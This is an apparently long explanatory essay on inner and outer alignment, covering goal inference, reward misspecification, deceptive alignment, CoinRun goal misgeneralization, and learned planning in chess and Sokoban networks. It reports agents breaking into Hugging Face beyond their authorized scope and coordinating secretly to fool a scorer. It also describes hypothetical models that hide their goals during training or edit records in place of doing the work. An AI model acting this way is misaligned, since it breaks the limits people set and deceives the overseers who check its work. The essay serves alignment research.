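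Experiments on real networks have had partial success with the simpler task of finding and changing the goal of a network trained to act. In a network that solves mazes, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels (groups of internal values) that track the location of its target, and they could partly steer the network by editing them. But the network had several goals that depended on context, and it stored the information redundantly and in many places. *Searching for Goals* describes training linear probes, which find a single direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a goal, on an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. Pushing the network along these directions didn't make it pursue other goals, though changing selected weights worked better.

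A target square in a maze is far simpler to find than a person's values, and neither of these networks was a model of the wider world. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more hopeful about such models, arguing that they will tend to form a separate module with a consistent internal format, which might let researchers decode the whole module at once. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network's concept of what people care about, if it has one, may be very fuzzy. That seems likely for a model trained only on prediction, because predicting what someone will do next rarely requires knowing what they would want in a world unlike ours.

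### Choosing the priors

The formula also needs several priors, which are assumptions about what is likely before seeing any evidence. The authors say that simplicity and intelligence probably shouldn't count equally, and suggest setting the balance by testing the method on simple agents whose goals are known. The balance strongly affects the result. If each bit of description counted double, U<sub>1</sub> in the table would have a weight of 2<sup>−12</sup> and U<sub>2</sub> a weight of 2<sup>−15</sup>, so the goal that ignores the colleague would be eight times as likely as the one that takes the colleague into account.

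Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. The utility function applies to the world model's latent states, so its simplicity is measured in the network's own representation. An idea that a person can express in one word might take thousands of bits to specify in that representation, and the authors worry that this could favour strange goals.

The random policies also need a prior. Suppose the utility function is "do exactly what the operator does", and the operator makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices that follow from a 300-bit rule. If random policies pick each answer by flipping a coin, the chance of matching the operator is 2<sup>−1000</sup>. This useless goal then has a g of 1,000 and a K of about 300, so it beats almost anything else. If policies with shorter descriptions are more likely instead, the chance of a match is about 2<sup>−300</sup>, so g falls to about 300 and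 the advantage disappears. A real goal can then win, but only if its g is larger than its K.

Finally, g is an average over possible worlds, and the proposal leaves open which worlds to include. If the average uses the AI's current beliefs, the operator might be about to die in every world it includes. Every policy would then do equally badly, and g would be zero however clever the operator was. If the average favours simple worlds, g measures how well the operator would do in unrealistically simple environments. The proposal also leaves open how much of the future a utility function should cover. A few minutes is too short to express what people value, and the whole history of the universe is too long to compute.

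### Do people have utility functions?

A commenter on the post raised a result by Stuart Armstrong, who also wrote *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The result is that a simplicity prior alone can't separate what people want from how badly they pursue it. Somebody who is good at achieving U behaves exactly like somebody who wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it, and both descriptions are about equally short. The authors replied that their formula also favours intelligence, which deals with the simplest case. If one random policy in 256 does at least as well as the operator by U, then about 255 in 256 do at least as well by the opposite of U. The opposite therefore gets a g of almost zero, and U comes out 255 times as likely as its opposite.

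It is less clear whether the formula works when people are inconsistent in messier ways. The authors consider two possibilities. People may maximise some utility function imperfectly but fairly well, in which case the method should find something close to that function if it uses a good prior. If they don't, the method will return a simple function whose best outcomes the operator would reject. The authors think the first possibility is more likely and call it an empirical question.

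Kosoy is more confident. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that people usually recognise their own irrational behaviour as irrational once they learn about it, which suggests that the behaviour isn't part of what they want. It also argues that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" only makes sense if people have more or less definite values. That is a good reason to assume that such values exist, but it doesn't show that this formula will find them. Kosoy had conjectured that if a perfectly optimal agent's behaviour fits two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a technical sense. According to a later note, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

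Kosoy also notes that an AI can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only from an agent that pursues it almost perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. If the agent is less capable, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of having the AI pursue it more effectively. Kosoy suggests giving the AI some advantage over the agent, such as faster computing, but no one has yet proved that this is enough.

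Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the AI should model people the way they want to be modelled. A smoker who wants to quit might ask the AI to treat the craving as a fault and the wish to quit as the real goal, even if the most accurate model of the smoker's behaviour treats the two equally. This would mean feeding the inferred preferences back into the choice of model. One of the authors loved the idea but didn't know how to formalise it, and Steiner hadn't done so either.

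### Acting on an uncertain goal

The Utiliscope produces a range of possible goals, and another reader pointed out that the search could use them badly. In a simplified version of the reader's example, the AI is considering an irreversible change. There is a 60% chance that the operator would value it at 100 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −100. Leaving things alone is worth 0. Making the change now is worth 20 on average. Asking the operator first is worth 60 on average, because the AI then makes the change only if the operator wants it.

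But suppose the search receives one averaged utility function and treats it as final. The change is then worth 20 whatever the operator replies. Asking leads to the change only 60% of the time, so asking is worth 12, and the AI goes ahead without asking. It may also try to stop anyone from updating the function later. The reader hoped to avoid this by making the goal a pointer to a concept in the world model, so that new evidence about the operator would change what the AI was trying to do.

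### What the authors came to think

The post ends by listing how its authors had changed their minds. Gillen had thought inner misalignment wasn't a central problem for designs like this one, but now thought it was the main problem with the approach. The learned heuristics might turn into optimisers with goals of their own, and the world model might become deceptively aligned. Gillen still suspected that training on prediction was less likely to produce deception than training on rewards in game-like environments, but added that this might be "dodgy intuition".

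Thomas, one of the co-authors, agreed about inner misalignment and no longer expected systems like EfficientZero to reach general intelligence. Thomas now thought the core of intelligence would be a powerful search learned inside a single network trained as a whole. If so, developers would have no hand-written search to attach a goal to. The post's reply is that a simple search might learn to carry out a more complex one by writing down a plan and repeatedly editing it. That might keep the design competitive, but the complex search would then be learned rather than hand-written.

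James, the third author, still thought that building the AI from separate parts might make it easier to align, but expected a smaller benefit than before. James wanted more experiments to test whether the definitions worked on neural networks, and had come to see the choice of priors as a big issue.

Gillen recalls in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that, after finishing the research programme that produced the post, they believed language models were safe because they only simulate, and that a little more training could turn them into superhuman helpers without much danger. Gillen later rejected this view, reasoning that a system must get past obstacles nobody foresaw to be useful at a superhuman level, and so must choose actions based on the outcomes it expects. Gillen went on to co-write a post arguing that catastrophe is the default outcome of training powerful AI without fundamental advances,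 and now says that most of what they wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent their current views on how difficult alignment is.

The 2022 design was always meant to choose actions for their results, so this later argument doesn't refute it. All the choosing was supposed to happen in the hand-written search, where developers could see the goal. The argument counts against the design to the extent that the search is too weak to get past new obstacles by itself and the learned parts have to do some of the choosing.

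## Why does a correct objective not settle what the agent wants?

Gillen and co-authors meant to give the inferred goal to a search algorithm that programmers had written. Developers more often make an agent by training a network to act. An oracle can help here too by rating the result of each task, and the training process then adjusts the network to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The network may still end up pursuing a different goal, even if every rating is correct.

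### Training an agent on the oracle's verdicts

Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that a language model could serve as the judge. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned for years that it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes the way people do. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already close to providing one, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Developers could describe an outcome to some later model, "GPT-N", and ask how good it was. Barnett added that this wouldn't make any AI care about the answers.

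In the discussion under the post, a reader spelled out the plan this suggests. Developers have an agent attempt all sorts of tasks, ask GPT-N whether the immediate results are good, and use its answers as the reward for training the agent. The reader's last step assumed "some solution to inner alignment" and concluded that the plan would succeed. Barnett agreed that this was basically the proposal and gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working, though any real version would need a lot of engineering that nobody could write down in advance.

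The reader then asked what the assumption about inner alignment covered. An agent trained this way might have any of these goals:

1. Produce outcomes that GPT-N rates as good.
2. Produce outcomes that GPT-N would rate as good if it were working normally.
3. Produce outcomes that are good.

Only an agent with the first goal would tamper with GPT-N if it could. Barnett tentatively chose the second. The reader replied that this could still go badly. If the agent came across harmful text that GPT-N, working normally, scored very highly, it would produce that text, even after training had ended and nobody was scoring it.

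Barnett described a solution to inner alignment as a way to train an AI to follow a set of objectives even in situations outside its training, including after deployment. Similarly, a child who learns that murder is wrong should still be moved by that as an adult with power over other people. The reader said this sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". That slightly overstates it, since somebody still has to provide the ratings, but the plan does use the oracle for the part that language models have made easier and assumes the rest.

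### What a score cannot distinguish

The difficulty doesn't depend on who gives the ratings. Suppose training uses the cases x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and r(x, y) is the score for doing y in case x. Let a and b be two agents that do the same thing in every one of these cases. Then

r(x<sub>1</sub>, a(x<sub>1</sub>)) + … + r(x<sub>n</sub>, a(x<sub>n</sub>)) = r(x<sub>1</sub>, b(x<sub>1</sub>)) + … + r(x<sub>n</sub>, b(x<sub>n</sub>)).

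For any r, even a perfect one, two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training case get the same total score, so the score gives no basis for selecting one over the other.

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the terms inner and outer alignment, gave an example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. They then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the model can't solve large mazes, it will get lost. If it can, it may go to the exit or to the arrow, and nothing it did in training shows which. Which one it goes to depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to find some networks more readily than others that score equally well.

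The argument doesn't show that training will find the wrong goal, and developers can make it less likely by adding cases in which the goals lead to different actions. How many they need depends on how rare such cases are. Imagine an agent that manages patients in the emergency department from the first section. One possible goal is that patients are treated promptly, and another is that the records show they were. Usually the only way to get the record is to treat the patient. But in one task in 10,000, the agent has a chance to edit the record instead. An oracle that is never fooled will give the edit a low rating, but only if such a task comes up. The chance that none does in *n* random tasks is

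(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>.

If one task in 10,000 gives the agent a chance to edit a record, the probability that a set of 10,000 tasks includes no such chance is about 37%. Getting that probability down to 1% takes about 46,000 tasks. If the hospital then gives the agent a million tasks, the agent will have about 100 chances to edit a record.

Even these figures are optimistic. A single low rating among thousands of high ones may not change the agent's goal, or may only teach it to leave one type of record alone. The calculation also assumes that the training tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face later. The standard mathematical guarantees about how well trained models generalise rest on a similar assumption. Hubinger considers it quite questionable, if only because the date keeps advancing and the world keeps changing. If a certain kind of task never occurs in training,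 the developers are certain to miss it, however many other tasks they add.

Developers could keep training the agent while people use it, but Hubinger argues that this would correct the agent only after it had acted on a case it hadn't seen before. That is good enough for mistakes people can undo, but not for a mistake nobody can recover from.

### When the agent knows it is in training

In the examples so far, cases where the two goals differ were rare in training by chance. In deceptive alignment, the agent's own choices keep those cases out of training. In Hubinger's example, a model wants green arrows and understands that it is being trained to reach exits. If it goes for the arrows now, training will change its goal, so it goes for the exits to keep that goal and perhaps collect many arrows later, when nobody is correcting it.

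Moving the arrows around in training won't expose this model, because it will ignore them wherever they are. Training can catch it only when it mistakes a training task for the real thing. If that happens once in a million tasks, 10,000 tasks have only about a 1% chance of catching it. Catching it may not help much, since the correction could remove the goal or just make the model more careful about when it acts on it. Hubinger thinks the problem becomes especially serious after developers have trained well on difficult variations, because by then they may have eliminated the models that pursue the wrong goal openly.

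This takes more than a misplaced goal. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the current task, contain enough information about training to predict its effects, and expect a later opportunity to pursue that goal. A model whose only goal is to reach exits would behave identically in training without any of this reasoning. A training process that strongly favours simple computations might therefore find that model first, but the two models' scores would be the same, so they couldn't be used to check which one it had found.

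### The CoinRun experiments

The best-known demonstration that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

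The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it got the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and the agent learned something much closer to the second.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin could be somewhere other than its position in training, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A program that randomly switched between moving right, jumping right and ducking right got it 55.50% of the time by bumping into it. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

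The agent's goal seems to have been mostly to reach the end of the level, with a slight pull towards the coin. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, as a baseline for complete indifference. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than an indifferent agent would, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

More varied training fixed the problem. The agent missed the coin less often as Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in a larger share of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. This is encouraging because the training didn't have to include every position, but the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate. The developers of a hospital agent would have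 to think of the record-editing goal before they could design tasks to rule it out.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence, where an agent simply performs badly in a new situation. A more accurate world model should reduce such failures. But if the part of the agent that scores outcomes is biased, a better world model can make things worse, because the agent becomes better at planning towards the wrong result. In any design that combines a learned goal with an oracle, improving the oracle would therefore also make the agent better at pursuing a mistaken goal.

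### The attack on Hugging Face

CoinRun agents are tiny by current standards and couldn't read instructions, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing those agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

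Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags instead, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked so they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and any agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

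The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the messages and reasoning they quote also clearly show the agents' interest in the scorer.

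The agents knew what they had been asked to do. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others noted that the attack was out of scope or unethical, but very few stopped. An agent can understand what it was asked to do without caring about it, as Barnett had allowed in 2023.

It is harder to tell whether the failure was outer or inner. A common test is whether the training score would have rewarded the behaviour. If so, the score was wrong and the failure is outer. If not, training failed to produce the behaviour that the score favoured, and the failure is inner. The scorer in this evaluation would have accepted a calculated flag. If the agents' training tasks had similar scorers, cheating would have earned reward, and we should expect the agents to have learned a general habit of targeting the scorer. But if training penalised every cheat that occurred,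 the agents must have learned "pass the check" from cases where passing the check and doing the task were the same thing, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level.

Wijk and colleagues can't settle this because their investigation did not cover what in training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover these causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

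A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything, either. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Several believed they were already disqualified, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain why they helped.

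Yoshua Bengio's explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) includes both kinds of failure. He writes that a system trained by trial and error keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, though they were only ever used to adjust it. Some of those rewards come from people's approval, which is a vague target, and people can be flattered or deceived. The model has also learned to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal can also generalise badly. This combination seems the most likely explanation for the Hugging Face agents, though it is a hypothesis about their training.

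The incident is not a clear case of deceptive alignment because the agents, though they put a lot of effort into deceiving a scorer, seem to have wanted the passing grade itself. A deceptively aligned model would treat the grade as a way to protect some other goal until later. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, but warned that their scans could have missed stronger examples.

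### A goal written as mathematics

One response is to separate the two problems completely. In formal-goal alignment, researchers first write a mathematical goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it. They then build an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. They call the first step outer alignment and the second inner alignment.

Their main candidate for the goal is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Leake and Persson formalised it mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* at Orthogonal, an organisation set up to pursue the plan. Suppose a person saves a file containing a question, spends a day thinking about it, and saves another file containing the answer. The goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question, such as how good a certain action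 would be. The person in this imagined day can also pose a question for another imagined day, so a chain of these days can add up to a very long deliberation. As with Christiano's deliberating user, nobody has to carry any of this out for the answer to be well defined.

The formula has to find the two files in a mathematical description of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* finds them with a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, along with a way to put different data in the same place. The function will nearly always return garbage when applied to other possible worlds, but the hope is that the cases where it works will stand out from the noise.

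QACI uses files because they are easier to define than most things people care about. A diamond or a strawberry is very hard to define in terms of physics. A file is a string of bits, and if 1,000 of them are random, the chance that some other given place contains the same string is 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The designers also want to avoid stating the goal in human concepts that an AI would have to interpret, because its interpretation could change as it learned. One critic replied that even the foundations of mathematics are open to interpretation, and that people would have to keep an AI aligned continuously.

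If the formula works, it completes the first step in an unusually strong sense, because whether maximising the goal would be good no longer depends on what sort of system does it. But this gives developers only a perfect r, and the earlier argument about scores applies to every r, including a perfect one. If they train a network to pursue the formula, they can still check its behaviour against the formula only on the cases they try, and even there they would have to approximate the formula. The alternative is to write the search by hand, which avoids training an agent but has its own difficulties. The plan's proponents put its chance of success below 50%, and perhaps below 10%.

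### Is the split a mistake?

Alex Turner thinks researchers shouldn't divide the problem this way. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), he criticises plans to capture what people want in a loss function (a training objective where lower scores are better), train an AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective.

Turner's first complaint is that this aims at the wrong motive. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, so they build a judge that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in making the AI want high estimates. The AI will make diamonds only if that is the best way to get a high estimate, so it has a reason to look for errors in the judge. Turner would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds themselves.

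Turner also argues that a loss function doesn't need to express the goal. It is a tool for changing a network, and it no more has to resemble the goal than a chisel has to resemble the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treat helps to teach the dog to stand. Similarly, developers trained GPT-3 to predict text as accurately as possible, but accurate prediction didn't become its goal, since people can easily prompt it to pick out examples that it will predict badly.

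The third argument is that human brains have circuits that produce reward, but people don't live to maximise those circuits' output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, isn't doing so. Turner cites a 1986 case of a woman who found it intensely pleasurable to stimulate herself with an electrode in her brain. She did it for days at a time and neglected her family and her health. If people were inner-aligned to their reward circuits, everyone would want to live roughly like this. On Turner's account, human values therefore came from a failure of inner alignment, and researchers who insist on solving inner alignment are ruling out the only process known to have produced such values. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against the split, enough to double the odds against it.

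Some of the people Turner is arguing with had already conceded a good deal. Christiano said in an interview that the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" suit one particular two-step strategy, and that the real problems probably won't divide neatly between them. Commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, he added that the reward only has to track what people want closely enough, in the situations the agent can reach, that the agent can't predict where the two differ. Hubinger has written that the biggest mistake in framing the terms was to assume one route to alignment, in which developers first choose a loss function that matches what people want and then look for a model that pursues it.

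Hubinger still defends a looser version, which Turner presents in a dialogue that Hubinger approved as reasonably accurate. In this version, developers who reward an agent for collecting gold coins want it to care about the coins. It is acceptable if the reward process can be fooled in principle, because the agent isn't supposed to care about the reward. In practice, developers will need more reward data to teach the agent that silver coins don't count, and perhaps to discourage deception. The two sides are fairly close here, since both want the agent to care about the coins and neither has a reliable way to ensure that it does.

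One reader of Turner's essay agreed that loss functions act like chisels and concluded that alignment is harder than people thought, because developers have even less control over the result. The argument about scores also applies to Turner's view, because the same sequence of corrections can leave a network with any of several goals. Turner himself describes the central problem as how to control the way an AI generalises.

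Another defence replaces the two steps with different ones. The first is to define a score for an agent's behaviour in every possible situation, including ones that never come up in training. The second is to prove that the trained agent scores well. Deceptive alignment then needs no special treatment, such as looking inside the network for a hidden goal, because a deceptive agent must do something bad in some situation, which lowers its score.

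The drawback is that developers need a formal model of the world to define "every possible situation", and calculating the score would be extremely hard. The model doesn't have to be perfect. If its probabilities for what will happen when a given agent acts are never off by more than one percentage point, and the agent is proved to cause no catastrophe in the model, then the chance of a catastrophe in reality is at most 1%. But the size of the error depends on the agent. An agent that can recognise where the model is wrong may behave badly only there, so the model has to be accurate in the situations that agent would bring about.

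## Does writing the search by hand remove the inner alignment problem?

If programmers write the search themselves, they don't have to train a network to act, so perhaps training can't instil a wrong goal. Discussions of this idea usually start from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the terms inner and outer alignment. The paper suggests that developers may not need to align a learned optimiser if they can stop training from producing one, and it lists hard-coded optimisation among the things that might help.

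The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if the system itself runs a search and explicitly represents its objective, so good results aren't enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the only search was done by whoever designed it. A network that always picks good chess moves might be running a search or applying many learned rules, and nobody can tell which by watching it play.

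### When training favours a learned search

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain why training might produce a search at all. Suppose a system will face N situations that each call for different behaviour. Training supplies a fixed amount of optimisation, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still in the running. If training spends all of it on rules for particular situations, each situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and share out the rest. Each situation then gets

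(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search that adds 20 bits in every situation uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, rules alone give each one 100 bits, and building the search reduces this to 70. With 100 situations, rules alone give each one only 10 bits, and building the search raises this to 25. Training therefore favours a search when the world is varied enough, which here means more than 25 situations.

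The model leaves out hand-written search, but it is easy to add. Suppose programmers supply a search worth 20 bits, the same as the learned one, and there are 100 situations. If the learned search would only repeat the written one's work, each situation gets 25 bits with the learned search and 30 without it, so building it is a waste. If the learned search would add to the written one, each situation gets 45 bits with it and 30 without it, so training favours building it as strongly as before. The 2019 suggestion relies on the first case, since its reasoning is that the learned parts have less to do when programmers write more of the optimisation explicitly.

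When the paper appeared online as a series of posts, a reader asked how hard-coding the search would help. In the paper's arrangement, programmers write the search but training still supplies the objective, and the danger was supposed to come from a wrong objective. The reply was that hard-coded search might prevent learned optimisers from arising, and that nobody had claimed it would align them.

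Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, saw a further benefit. If programmers write the search, they know where it gets its objective, so they can train that part directly towards a goal they want or force it to take a certain form. If training produces the search, they have to find which weights in an enormous network hold the objective. Mikulik added that the learned objective could still be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. The benefit also assumes, he said, that no other part of the system has become an optimiser, which is hard to ensure.

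### Why learned parts return

An agent with no learned shortcuts has to examine every plan. If it has ten options at each of ten steps, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible plans. At one oracle call a second, scoring them all would take about 317 years. An oracle a million times as fast would finish in under three hours, but extending the plans from ten steps to sixteen would bring the time back to about 317 years.

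A learned heuristic that keeps two options at each of ten steps leaves 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sequences, which the original oracle can score in 17 minutes. The code that compares the scores hasn't changed, but the heuristic discards all except about one in ten million plans before the oracle scores any of them.

Even a well-behaved heuristic makes mistakes. If it drops the best option 5% of the time at each step, the best plan has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of surviving all ten steps. Scattered mistakes like these mostly make the agent less competent. A heuristic that had become an optimiser with its own objective would err in a consistent direction. It couldn't get a low-scoring plan chosen if better ones remained, because the hand-written search still picks the highest-scoring plan it receives. But if one in a thousand of the ten billion possible plans would satisfy the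 judge, there are ten million satisfactory plans, and the heuristic largely determines which of them the search compares. In the hospital, every plan that reaches the judge might make the staff more dependent on the software.

Some tasks avoid this problem. For example, a bad hint to a proof checker can waste time but can't make an invalid proof valid. Most practical plans have no such check, which is partly why Gillen came to see inner misalignment as the main problem with the 2022 design.

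### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has the structure these plans call for. Its programmers wrote a tree search, which explores moves and possible replies, and a neural network guides the search. The network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the search spends more time on the more probable moves. The value estimates who will win from a given position. The engine plays the move that the search has visited most. Training rewards the policy for matching the share of visits that a search gave to each move, so the policy is a learned heuristic trained to predict the result of a hand-written search.

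In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the tree search and studied the network alone. The network has about 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network solves the puzzle by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

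The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They left the altered square and the first move's square out of the comparison because both were bound to matter. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

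Two other tests supported the same conclusion. The researchers found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple probe to predict the later move from the network's internal values. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

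These puzzles were chosen to need look-ahead, and following one line of play isn't yet a search, because a search has to compare several lines. Later work gives some evidence of comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Interfering with a later square in one line often made the first move of the other more probable, as we would expect if the network were weighing the two, though Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves along largely parallel internal pathways.

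A chess network should look ahead for good moves, so none of this is evidence of a wrong goal. It does count against the hope that the learned parts won't learn to do anything similar if the search is written by hand. The written search may even have encouraged look-ahead, because looking ahead is a good way to predict what a search will find. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes the general process, in which a network learns to do in a few steps what a system previously did in many. It gives the example of board-game programs that absorbed the output of a compute-intensive search into their weights. Leela's developers still train it this way. The network studied in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) learned its policy from the recorded statistics of tree searches.

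The benefits of learned and hand-written search also seem to add up, at least in part. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network design that plays better even when used without search, and the complete engine became stronger when its developers installed the new network. Some or all of that gain may have come from better rules of thumb instead of deeper look-ahead. But as long as a better network makes a better engine, developers will keep improving the network.

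### When the heuristic overrides the right answer

Leela also gives a small example of a learned heuristic departing from a correct objective. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the internal values at each layer into move probabilities, to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. They repeated the tests for look-ahead and found it working much as it does in puzzles the network solves. But the late layers shifted probability towards cautious moves, and most of these puzzles required a sacrifice.

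To check that caution was responsible, the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, so the caution is sometimes useful.

The training objective did not cause the errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the training targets on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The positions had most likely never come up in training, and a learned tendency that worked well in ordinary games carried over to them. The same thing happened in CoinRun, but here the tendency developed in a heuristic used by a hand-written search.

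Given enough time, the written search corrected the mistakes and the complete engine found the right moves, though it needed more search than it would have with the probabilities from the layer before last. Leela can recover because a low probability only makes the search explore a move later. The heuristic in the ten-step example deletes options, and further searching can't bring them back. Designers could copy Leela and let the heuristic set priorities without deleting anything, but that protects them only if the search has time to reach the low-priority plans, and it doesn't when there are 10 billion plans and it checks one a second.

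### Planning with no written search

Researchers have also studied networks that have no hand-written search. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The best-studied network for this game is trained with reinforcement learning and runs its three layers three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced routes. To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the network's internal values to mark the long one as the plan. At the layer where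 this worked best, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials when they edited its own path and in 80.6% when they edited a box's path. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for a few steps first. Bush and colleagues note that agents of this type have also outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. MuZero runs a hand-written tree search over a learned world model, so in this case insisting on a hand-written search would have meant somewhat worse performance.

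Researchers took longer to establish whether the Sokoban network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to improve its plan. But they found no sign that it scored complete plans against each other, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search.

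An overlapping team then examined the mechanism in more detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to 59 of the network's 96 channels. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could watch routes grow square by square and shrink back from obstacles. Where two routes conflicted, each suppressed the other until only the stronger was left. They concluded that learned optimisers that act as agents exist, and that this network is one.

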